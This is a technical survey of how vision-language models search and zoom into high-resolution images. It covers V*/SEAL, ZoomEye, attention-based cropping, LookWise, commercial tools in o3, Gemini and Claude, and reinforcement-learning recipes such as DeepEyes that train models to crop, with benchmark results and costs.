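Visual Sketchpad tells the model in its prompt that it is bad at giving coordinates and should get its boxes from a detector. Later models learned to choose the boxes themselves. The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) describes the newest stage as single models that inspect and manipulate images without relying on external tools. Ordinary software still crops the image, but the same model requests the crop and interprets it.

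*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of this design to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI says work without separate specialised models. Open models such as DeepEyes learned to crop through reinforcement learning, and the developers of Qwen3-VL and GLM-5V-Turbo trained their models to zoom and crop. Some newer models still use programs in a different form, writing and running their own image-processing code.

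## Searching a large image by repeated zooming

An 8K photograph can be divided into 180 squares of 448 by 448 pixels. A system could show each square to a vision-language model and ask whether it contains the target, much as Visual Sketchpad's search tool ran a detector at 16 window positions, but this would take 180 model calls per target. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce the number of calls by starting from a coarse view and enlarging only the promising parts.

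### V* and the SEAL system

The search method V*, from Wu and Xie, is part of a larger system called SEAL. SEAL contains two models, both built on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. One answers questions and the other searches:

1. The answering model receives the question and the whole picture, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. If it can't answer, it lists the objects it needs. Wu and Xie trained this behaviour on 100,000 questions about objects that were missing from the picture or smaller than 20 by 20 pixels.
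2. For each listed object, the search model receives the picture and an instruction to locate the object. It outputs a bounding box with a confidence score, and a heatmap of places where the object might be. If the confidence is above 0.5, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the software checks the heatmap. A clear peak is a target cue, and the software uses it directly. If there is no clear peak, the software asks the search model for the object's most likely location. For a flag, the answer might be the roof of a building. The model then produces a heatmap of the roof, which serves as a contextual cue.
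4. The software divides the picture into four equal parts. These are normally quarters, but if one side is more than twice as long as the other, they are four strips cut across the longer side. It scores each part from the heatmap and adds it to a queue.
5. The software takes the part with the highest score from the queue and repeats the process from step 2 on that part alone. If it reaches the smallest allowed size everywhere without success, it accepts the best box so far, provided that its confidence is at least 0.3.
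6. A crop of each object and its coordinates go into a "visual working memory", together with the question and the whole picture. The answering model uses this memory to answer.

With one or two crops, the memory gives each crop 256 visual tokens and the whole image only 32.

The name V* alludes to A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A* ranks each option by the distance already travelled plus an estimate of the distance left. V* treats the distance already travelled as the same for every part of the image, so only the heatmap score determines the search order.

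These were the V* Bench scores in late 2023, in per cent correct:

| System | Attributes | Relative position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| VisProg | 31.3 | 56.6 | 41.4 |
| MM-REACT | 34.8 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 40.9 | 59.2 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 43.5 | 56.6 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4V | 51.3 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| SEAL | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.4 |

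The comparison is now of historical interest. Qwen3-VL-4B, a later and smaller open model, scores 89.5% without any search.

Most of SEAL's lead came from the search. A LLaVA model trained on the same questions but without search scored 45.0%. When Wu and Xie filled the memory with boxes from an ordinary object detector, the score rose to about 62%, still 13 points below the full system.

The cues also shortened the search. V* needed 4.65 steps on average to reach a target, compared with 6.62 for the best fixed order. Without the target cue it needed 5.22 steps, and without the contextual cue 5.36. These averages include only successful searches. Searching for each target took about six seconds on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

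### ZoomEye's tree of regions

V* requires a specially trained search model. *ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead has an ordinary vision-language model judge each region. It treats the picture as a tree, with the whole picture as the root. Each region is divided into four quarters, which become its children, until the regions fit the encoder's input size. For an encoder that takes 384 pixels, a photograph 3,000 pixels wide gives three levels below the root.

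The model first names the objects it needs to find. The software then asks the model up to three yes-or-no questions about a region: whether the object is there, whether zooming in further might reveal it, and whether the region is enough to answer the original question. The software converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score from −1 to 1, where 0.6 means "yes" has a probability of 80%.

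A slightly simplified version of the search for one object looks like this:

```
search(picture, object, question):
    queue = [picture]
    limit = 0.6
    opened = 0
    next_cut = 3 * depth of tree
    best = none

    while queue is not empty:
        view = take the view with the highest priority
        opened = opened + 1

        if opened >= next_cut:
            limit = limit - 0.1
            next_cut = next_cut + 2
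            if limit < 0: return nothing

        view.answer = score("Could you answer the question?", view)
        if best is none or view.answer > best.answer:
            best = view
        if best.answer >= limit: return best

        for part in quarters of view:      # none for the smallest views
            present = score("Is the object here?", part)
            hidden  = score("Might zooming in reveal it?", part)
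            part.priority = w * present + (1 - w) * hidden
            add part to queue
```

The weight $w$ grows with depth:

$$w = b + (1-b)\left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the region's depth, $D$ is the depth of the tree and $b$ is a constant, 0.2 or 0.6 depending on the model. Near the root, small objects are hard to make out, so the guess about what zooming might reveal has more influence. (The published listing attaches the two weights the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it. The version above follows the explanation.)

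The search stops when it meets the limit. A high limit keeps the software from accepting the wrong region, but the search might never meet it, so the software lowers the limit once it has opened a certain number of views.

When the search ends, the software crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains all the regions it found, and the model answers from that crop. Most models also receive the whole picture with the rectangle marked in red. For counting questions, the search continues past the first match and collects every region that probably contains the object, down to a fixed depth.

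ZoomEye raised V* Bench accuracy from 48.7% to 83.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 77.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. To compare ZoomEye with SEAL more fairly, Shen, Zhao and colleagues also trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with the same 224-pixel input as SEAL. With ZoomEye, this model scored 81.6%, six points more than SEAL.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model, answered 93.5% of questions correctly when the final rectangle of its search covered at least half of the target, and 54.6% when it didn't. The crop may not explain the whole difference, because objects that are easy to find may also be easy to describe.

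### What a search costs

A tree with three levels below the root and four children per view has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 views. The root needs only the question about answering, since nothing competes with it for priority. Every other view needs two calls to set its priority and a third if the search opens it. The number of calls for one object is then:

| Course of the search | Views opened | Calls |
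|---|---|---|
| Every choice is right and the target is at the lowest level | 4 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| The limit falls below zero before any view qualifies | 21 | at most 20 + 160 = 180 |
| The search opens every view, with no falling limit | 85 | 85 + 168 = 253 |

In the second case, the limit drops at the ninth view and at every second view after that, so it falls below zero at the 21st view, which the model doesn't assess. Naming the objects and writing the final answer add two calls per question. A question about two objects needs two searches. Each yes-or-no call is short because the software uses only the probability of the next word, but the model still has to process an image.

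Cutting each view into more parts reduces the number of steps but can increase the number of model calls. ZoomEye took an average of 8.2 steps with four parts per view and 5.0 with 16, and accuracy was slightly higher with 16. But ranking the parts of each opened view takes eight calls with four parts and 32 with 16. If a step is one opened view, the average search takes up to 66 calls with four parts and up to 134 with 16.

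Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *CVSearch*, timed several methods with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single graphics processor. SAM 3 is a separate model that outlines objects named in a prompt, and RAP is a search method that divides the picture into patches of a fixed size. Converted from questions per minute to seconds per question, their results are:

| Method | V* Bench accuracy | Seconds | HR-Bench 8K accuracy | Seconds |
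|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the whole picture | 71.2% | 7 | 65.3% | 8 |
| One crop chosen by SAM 3 | 84.3% | 17 | 68.1% | 11 |
| ZoomEye | 85.3% | 88 | 69.8% | 88 |
| RAP | 84.8% | 91 | 76.0% | 103 |
| CVSearch | 90.1% | 59 | 75.6% | 31 |

On V* Bench, ZoomEye took five times as long as SAM 3 and scored one point higher. CVSearch saves time by trying the faster methods first. It prompts the model to judge whether the whole picture is enough, then calls SAM 3, and searches region by region only if SAM 3 doesn't find the expected number of objects.

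### Cropping where the model's attention falls

*BVS* (2026) distinguishes searches that explore a picture from scratch, such as ZoomEye, from methods that start with a map of where the target is likely to be. This map can come from the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. High weights on some visual tokens suggest that the model is using the part of the picture they represent.

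Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four open models on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. In most layers, the part of the picture with the answer received more attention than an average box of the same size. This was about equally true whether the model answered correctly or not, so the models often attended to the right place even when they couldn't read what was there. However, above-average attention doesn't mean that the right place received the most attention.

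Some visual tokens receive a lot of attention regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing two attention maps:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

$A(x,q)$ is the attention the model gives each part of picture $x$ as it begins to answer question $q$, and $q'$ is a request for a general description of the picture. The ratio $A(x,q)/A(x,q')$ is 3 for a part that receives three times as much attention for the question as for the description.

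A second version replaces the division with gradients. It multiplies each attention weight by how much a small increase in that weight would raise the model's confidence in its first answer word. A third uses only the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it also works for models without attention.

To turn a map into a crop, the software slides windows of several sizes across it and finds the position with the highest total of map values for each size. It then picks the window whose total stands out most from the totals of neighbouring windows. The model receives this crop with the original picture.

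V* Bench photographs are too large for a single map from LLaVA-1.5, so Zhang and colleagues divided them into blocks, made a map for each and joined the maps. Relative attention then raised the model's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%, compared with 47.6% without the blocks. With blocks, the gradient-weighted version reached 57.1% and pixel gradients reached 46.1%. The best method raised the accuracy of another model, InstructBLIP, by about seven points.

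The attention methods take about a second per image on a GPU. But they select only one window, and Zhang and colleagues report that these methods help less with counting and with relations between objects.

### How searches fail

When an 8K photograph is shrunk to 384 pixels across, a 60-pixel street sign is only three pixels wide, and the model has to guess which quarter of the image might contain it. If it guesses wrong, ZoomEye can return to the other quarters because they stay in the queue, but each wrong guess uses up calls and brings the search closer to a lower limit. If the model confidently but wrongly answers "yes", the search ends in the wrong place.

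CVSearch avoids the early guess by starting with the smallest regions and working up to larger ones. It first discards regions with little visual variety, such as open sky. Li, Kang and colleagues compared this order with the reverse, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. On HR-Bench 8K, starting with the smallest regions raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.9% and nearly doubled the speed. On V* Bench, which has smaller images, accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

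A fixed grid can split objects because it is placed without regard to what is in the picture. In examples from Li, Kang and colleagues, ZoomEye's grid cuts a truck down the middle and RAP splits a church into many pieces. Wu and Xie acknowledge the same weakness in V* and suggest making the parts overlap. CVSearch groups neighbouring areas that look alike and draws its regions around them.

Changing the shape of the regions made little difference by itself. In a top-down search, replacing the grid with these regions left accuracy unchanged on V* Bench, lowered it by 1.2 points on HR-Bench 4K and raised it by half a point on HR-Bench 8K. Most targets in these tests are small, so grid lines probably cross few of them.

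*Visual Parallel Search* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the grid. Its main model can request a grid of 9 to 64 tiles. Copies of a second model inspect all the tiles at once, and each returns a short report with any evidence, a possible answer and a confidence score. The main model reads the reports and zooms in on one region or on a rectangle that covers several neighbouring tiles, so it can see an object whole even if the grid split it.

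Tao and colleagues compared this grid method with letting the same model choose its own crops one after another. On HR-Bench 8K, the grid raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 69.0% to 76.1%. For the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.3%, which is within the variation between runs. The stronger model apparently chose good crops without the grid. The comparison doesn't account for the additional computation that the tile readers need.

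When two objects are far apart, separate crops show each one clearly but don't show their relative positions. SEAL supplies the objects' coordinates as text, and its answering model had to learn to compare them. During a training run on questions about relative position, the error barely fell for a long time, then suddenly dropped to zero.

ZoomEye's single rectangle keeps the objects' arrangement, but if they are in opposite corners, the rectangle covers almost the whole image and shrinking it blurs them again. For models with a small fixed input, Shen, Zhao and colleagues paste the separate crops onto a blank canvas in roughly their original positions.

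Zooming can still lower accuracy on questions about position. On aerial and satellite pictures from MME-RealWorld, a test based on practical tasks, ZoomEye lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on position from 61.4% to 48.5%. In one published example, the search found the target but the model still gave the wrong position. ZoomEye raised the model's accuracy on the colour of people's clothing and similar details in surveillance pictures from 24.7% to 44.9%. After Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use image tools, its score on V* Bench's relative-position questions similarly fell from 71.1% to 57.9%, although its overall score rose.

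A correct crop doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one CVSearch failure, the crop showed the right car, which was silver, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B output "blue".

### Deciding whether to crop

Some crops turn a right answer into a wrong one. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is shown a street photograph and asked what drivers are prohibited from doing. From the whole picture, the model correctly answered "speeding". With an added crop of a sign that reads "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down", which is what drivers are supposed to do. In another example, the model was asked what brown powder was on a drink. It answered "cocoa" with and without the crop, so the crop only added time.

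LookWise therefore has the model answer from the whole picture first. It then calculates the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $P(y_t)$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. If $C$ reaches a threshold, the model keeps its first answer. With a threshold of 0.96, an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.70 would lead to a crop, because its confidence is 0.84. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes the answer, so the check adds almost no computation.

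Below the threshold, the model extracts the object names from the question. The software uses the attention to each name to choose the crop, and the model answers again with both the original picture and the crop. This works better than the older method, which uses attention to the whole question. On a V* Bench question about a steel ladder and a wagon, the older method focused on the ladder and missed the wagon. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, searching by object name raised the V* Bench score from 75.9% to 85.9%, even when LookWise cropped every picture.

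Deciding when to crop adds less accuracy. These results are also for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The questions in A-OKVQA require general knowledge and often concern large objects.

| Test | Method | Pictures cropped | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | always crop | 100% | 71.96% | 26 min |
| A-OKVQA | crop when unsure | 32% | 73.10% | 13 min |
| V* Bench | always crop | 100% | 85.86% | 64 min |
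| V* Bench | crop when unsure | 77% | 86.38% | 78 min |

LookWise halved the time on A-OKVQA. On V* Bench it took longer despite making fewer crops, probably because it needed a first answer to every question and a second answer to most. It answered one more of the 191 V* Bench questions correctly.

The A-OKVQA result also depends on a threshold of 0.734, which Shen, Huang and colleagues chose by comparing settings on that test. With a threshold of 0.96 for all tests, accuracy was 72.2% and LookWise skipped only about 10% of the crops. A confidence threshold also can't prevent mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because the model skips the crop in those cases.

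Shen, Huang and colleagues compared LookWise with the earlier methods on two models:

| Model and test | No crop | Zhang and colleagues | ZoomEye | LookWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, V* Bench | 48.7% | 56.0% | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HR-Bench 8K | 32.1% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, V* Bench | 75.9% | 75.9% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, HR-Bench 8K | 58.9% | 64.9% | 68.4% | 70.0% |

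LookWise ran about four times as fast as ZoomEye on HR-Bench 8K, where ZoomEye took more than ten hours. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LookWise lost little or no accuracy compared with ZoomEye. With LLaVA-1.5, ZoomEye's tree search was far more accurate on V* Bench. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so its attention map is too coarse to locate a very small object, whereas ZoomEye enlarges each region before the model assesses it.

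## OpenAI's o3 and the commercial systems that followed

ZoomEye and LookWise follow a search procedure that researchers wrote. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller, cheaper o4-mini, which choose their own image operations as they reason. They can crop, enlarge, rotate, flip or enhance an uploaded picture. In ChatGPT they could also combine these operations with web search and Python code, and people soon used them to work out where photographs were taken.

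### Two published examples

In the notebook example from the launch, the user didn't mention that the writing was upside down. OpenAI's *图像思考* (2025), the Chinese edition of the announcement, reproduces the log, which contains four returned images and two short notes on the reasoning. The second note begins by repeating two steps from the first, loading the file and finding the text upside down. Users see only summaries of o3's reasoning, so the repetition may come from the model or from the summary.

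In the other example, the user uploaded a maze and asked for a path through it in red. The model took 1 minute 44 seconds and did most of the work by measuring pixels:

1. It loaded the file, which was 404 by 404 pixels, and tried to separate the black walls from the white paths by brightness. Every brightness value was zero, which means black.
2. It printed the raw numbers and found that the file also stored the transparency of each pixel. The paths weren't white but transparent, and their hidden colour value was black. From then on, the model used transparency to separate paths from walls.
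3. It looked for gaps in the outer wall and found one at the top and one at the bottom, both between columns 195 and 208. It set the start and end points in column 201.
4. It ran a breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards one step at a time and therefore finds a shortest route. It excluded the outermost pixels, so the route couldn't go around the maze.
5. It drew the resulting route, 1,144 pixels long, in red.

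The model twice thickened the walls and counted the separate areas that remained. It got the same count both times and used neither result in its solution.

A model that crops an image still has to interpret the crop. Here, the model worked out how the file represented the maze and where the route should start and end, but an ordinary algorithm found the route.

### Scores, limits and missing details

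OpenAI tested both models at a high "reasoning effort", a setting that lets a model write more before it answers. It reported the best results to date on five sets of questions:

- MMMU and MathVista, which cover science, technology and mathematics
- CharXiv, which is about reading charts
- VLMs are Blind, which tests basic perception
- V* Bench, where the score was 95.7%

The models could not browse the web during the perception tests. OpenAI later revised o3's scores on the CharXiv, MathVista and VLMs are Blind benchmarks because the original tests had not included a change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

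OpenAI compared the new models with its earlier ones, which differed in both training and tools. It didn't publish o3's accuracy on the same questions without tools, so the 95.7% doesn't show how much the image operations contributed.

The announcement also lists three weaknesses. The models sometimes made unnecessary tool calls, which lengthened their reasoning. They could misread a picture even after useful tool calls, much as Qwen2.5-VL called a silver car blue after cropping the image correctly. When asked the same question several times, they could approach it differently each time and get some answers wrong.

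Unnecessary steps were also common in models that reasoned only in text. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a test of visual perception, found that models such as QVQ often kept criticising their own reasoning after reaching the correct answer. Models did significantly better when they returned to the image over several turns of conversation than when they looked once and then reasoned in text.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o3 and o4-mini. In a second announcement on the same day, OpenAI (2025) stated that reinforcement learning had taught the models how and when to use tools. During o3's development, the company increased both the computation for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at answer time about tenfold. Neither announcement describes the training questions, the rewards, the size of the models or the resolution at which they receive images. Outsiders therefore can't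 tell whether OpenAI rewarded only correct answers or also rewarded useful crops. Most of what researchers know about training such models comes from open models.

OpenAI has since removed o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT and is phasing them out of its API, which will make the 2025 results harder to check.

### An early outside test

The day after the launch, the computer vision company Roboflow published a short test of both models. Roboflow's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reports these answers:

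| Task | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count four coins | five | five, then four when asked again |
| Name the film a scene comes from | correct | correct |
| Copy out a paragraph | words correct, italics missing | words correct, italics missing |
| Find the price of a pizza on a menu | correct | correct |
| Find the tax on a receipt | wrong ($0.30) | correct ($2.30) |
| Read the serial number on a tyre | correct | correct |
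| Give the coordinates of a dog | wrong | box too loose and cut off part of the dog |

Roboflow counted three passes for o3 and four for o4-mini. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the very small GPT-4.1 nano, which answer without a long chain of thought, both did better. Roboflow's writer was particularly surprised by the coin-counting result, because most other models had counted the coins correctly.

Seven questions are too few to rank models, and o3 and o4-mini probably had no image tools in this test. Roboflow used OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, rather than the ChatGPT app. On launch day, OpenAI wrote that its main API for developers would "soon" support running code within a model's reasoning. If the playground also lacked this feature, the models answered from the original pictures, and the test measured their accuracy without tools.

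### Gemini and code execution

Google introduced its version, Agentic Vision, on 27 January 2026. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop like Visual Sketchpad's, in which the model writes Python code to change or measure the image. For example, when a user asks how many fingers are on a hand, Gemini 3 Flash draws a numbered box around each finger before giving the total. PlanCheckSolver, a service that checks building plans against regulations, has the model crop details such as roof edges, which raised accuracy by 5%.

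Google reports that running code improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original score. A model that scores 70% would rise to between 75 and 80% if they are percentage points, or to between 73.5 and 77% if they are percentages of the original score.

Google trained Gemini 3 Flash to zoom in on small details without being asked, but rotating a picture or doing calculations on it still needed an explicit prompt at the time. In OpenAI's notebook example, o3 rotated the photograph unprompted, though companies tend to pick examples that work. Developers who use Gemini 3 Flash through Google's API also have to switch on code execution, or the model can't crop at all.

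### Claude with and without tools

Anthropic's Claude models likewise depend on the developer for image tools when they run through the API. *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) provides code for a tool that enlarges every crop until it fills the token budget. The guide now includes measurements from July 2026.

The budget is 4,784 visual tokens for Anthropic's high-resolution models, such as Claude Fable 5, and 1,568 for the others. Both are much less than the 16,384 tokens that DeepEyes allows. An 8K photograph has to shrink to 2,576 pixels across to fit the larger budget, so the 60-pixel street sign from the earlier example would be about 20 pixels wide.

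Yasser and Abrams demonstrate the tool on a chart with six closely spaced lines. They asked Claude which of two products had the higher output in a month when their lines were about eight pixels apart. Claude chose the wrong product in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and the right one in all 40 attempts with it.

The chart measures 1,325 by 777 pixels and takes only 1,344 tokens, so Claude received it at full size both times. Zooming added no detail, but it spread the eight-pixel gap between the lines over many more patches. In the original view, the gap is less than a third of the width of one patch. Claude also took more steps with the tool, so the demonstration can't separate their effect from that of the enlargement.

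Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, is a harder test. It has 100 questions about specialised charts, such as contour maps and the candlestick charts that traders use. The zoom tool raised Fable 5's accuracy from 29% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. It also raised the average cost per question from 8 to 95 cents for Fable 5 and from 2 to 64 cents for Sonnet 5, because each request resends the conversation along with the new crop.

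Anthropic publishes similar comparisons in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In these tests, the models get a cropping tool and also an isolated computer on which they can run code on the image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the following scores, each averaged over five runs:

| Test | Tools | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
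| Chartography | without | 29.6% | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Chartography | with | 83.0% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | without | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.437 |
| BenchCAD | with | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | without | 83.4% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| GDP.pdf | with | 85.5% | 87.1% | 85.1% |

On Chartography, tools raised scores by 44 to 53 percentage points and cut Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13 points to three. Anthropic found that letting a model crop and analyse a chart with code could be much more cost-effective than just letting it think for longer.

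In BenchCAD, the model receives pictures of an industrial part from several sides and must write a program that builds the part in 3D. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Tools nearly doubled Fable 5.1's score. Much of this gain may come from the model's ability to run its program, look at the part it has built and correct it, rather than from seeing the original pictures better.

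GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on real professional documents, such as dosage tables and company filings, and the score is the share of marking criteria that the answers meet. Tools raised Fable 5's score by 4.4 points and Opus 5's by 2.1, but Fable 5.1 scored 0.3 points lower with them. Many of the tasks require the model to combine information from different pages, and looking more closely at one page does little to help with that.

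An earlier system card, from April 2026, covers FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. According to *Section 6*, a set of outside notes on that card, tools raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.5% to 75.1%, just below the 77.0% of human experts. Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools, already above the experts, and 89.0% with tools.

The system cards give test results with cropping and code combined, so they don't show what cropping contributes by itself. Fable 5 scored 73% on Chartography with only the zoom tool and 84.2% with both, but code may not explain the whole difference, because the model's score without tools was also higher in the system card (36.6%) than in the guide (29%). The system card's scores are averages of five runs at the highest effort setting, while Yasser and Abrams asked each question once.

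### What the best models still got wrong in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and called it "the new state-of-the-art model for tasks involving vision". As evidence, it said Fable 5 had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* using little more than the images on the screen, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools.

The journalist Timothy Lee tested this claim that week. He had documented leading models' weaknesses on images since 2024, including trouble reading analogue clocks and counting objects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could now consistently solve many problems that the best models of 2025 could not. Fable 5 was perhaps slightly ahead, and Google's Gemini models could not match either. Lee still judged the geometric reasoning of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to be about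 as good as a young child's, and suggested that superhuman performance on such tasks may require changes to the models' basic design. Over the same period, the models had improved far more at coding.

Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* gives a different ranking, based on 67 tasks with real-world pictures, including finding defects, counting objects and reading documents. Fable 5 completed 50 of them and came tenth, behind GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. Each task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so a few different answers could move a model several places. The two tests also cover different skills, and a model that is good at inspecting products may still be poor at geometry.

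Tools may matter here too. Roboflow ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's API at maximum effort. If Roboflow did not add a zoom tool, the model had to answer from a single view of each picture, without the help that had more than doubled its accuracy on Chartography.

Anthropic has since released two newer versions, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) lists vision among the improvements. Progress without tools has been slower than the scores with tools might suggest. Without tools, Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Fable 5 on Chartography but still got more than half of the questions wrong.

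## Training a model to call image operations by reinforcement learning

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI released o3, two research groups published full recipes for training open models to crop images. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the model gradually stopped cropping when they rewarded only correct answers. Later work has tried to keep models cropping, to make the crops more useful, or to catch bad crops before they lead to a wrong answer.

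### The training loop

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, use a loop that most later recipes share:

1. The model attempts each of 256 questions 16 times.
2. The software returns each crop the model requests, up to six per rollout.
3. A checker scores the final answer, which gives the rollout its reward.
4. The software compares the 16 rewards for the same question and calculates an advantage for each rollout. This number is positive if the rollout did better than its group and negative if it did worse.
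5. Training makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the text of the others less likely.

One round takes 4,096 rollouts, and the whole run of 80 rounds takes about 328,000.

Step 4 uses GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model answers a question about a street sign four times and is right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong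 one has −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

In step 5, training increases the following sum over every token $t$ of every rollout $i$:

$$J = \sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}\,\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good rollout stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. Lai and colleagues set the upper limit for Mini-o3 at 30% and the lower limit at 20%.

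The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens of returned images. The model did not choose the image tokens, which the cropping software produced, so training has no behavior to encourage or discourage at those positions. The crops still affect training indirectly because the model's later text depends on them.

### Why models stop cropping

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call the problem a "learning trap". They told Qwen2.5-VL-7B in its prompt that it could crop images and pick out video frames, but did not train it to do so. It used these operations in 20% of its rollouts. Of those rollouts, 41% ran into a software error and only 23% ended in a correct answer, compared with 50% of the rollouts that reasoned in text alone.

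GRPO therefore makes the model less likely to use the operations, so it gets less practice with them. Many training questions also don't need a closer look, so the model can earn the full reward without cropping. Su and colleagues first used worked examples to teach the model the operations, but ordinary reinforcement learning still reduced the share of rollouts that used them from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps.

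### DeepEyes and the conditional bonus

Zheng and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Xi'an Jiaotong University, wanted to train a model without any worked examples. They addressed the trap by changing the reward and by selecting suitable questions. The reward for a rollout is:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + c\,B$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards a correct answer, and $R_{\text{format}}$ penalises badly structured output. $B$ is a bonus for cropping at least once. The factor $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no bonus for cropping if its answer is wrong.

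*Learning Where to Look* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, with 0.8 for a correct answer and 1.2 for the bonus. With those weights, the advantages for four rollouts on the street sign question would be:

| Rollout | No bonus | Bonus for a crop with a right answer | Bonus for any crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the sign, answers correctly | +1.00 | +1.59 | +1.39 |
| Doesn't crop, answers correctly | +1.00 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
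| Crops the sky, answers wrongly | −1.00 | −0.86 | +0.28 |
| Doesn't crop, answers wrongly | −1.00 | −0.86 | −1.39 |

If any crop earned the bonus, the rollout that cropped the sky and answered wrongly would score higher than the one that answered correctly without a crop. The conditional bonus avoids this, but it barely encourages the correct answer without a crop.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model with each reward. The results are in per cent correct:

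| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any crop | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus for a crop with a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The model without a bonus soon stopped cropping, and on HR-Bench it ended up worse than before training. The loss of the crops can't fully explain this decline, because a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same questions to reason only in text scored 75.4% on HR-Bench 4K. The text-only model also scored 88.5% on V* Bench, so the training, rather than the crops, may account for much of the improvement there.

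The conditional bonus can also encourage unnecessary crops. If all 16 rollouts for a question are correct, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO favours the rollouts that cropped, even if the question was easy. Lai and colleagues found that DeepEyes used its tool about once per question on HR-Bench 4K, whose images usually fit within the model's token budget at full size.

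### Questions that make a crop worthwhile

The DeepEyes training set has about 47,000 questions. Some 22,000 are about small details in photographs and come from the training data for V*. Another 14,000 are about scientific charts and diagrams, and 11,000 require arithmetic, common sense or other reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues removed questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B always or never answered correctly, because the model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. They also removed questions with wrong or unclear answers. Of the photograph questions, they kept only those the model could answer when given a crop of the right region.

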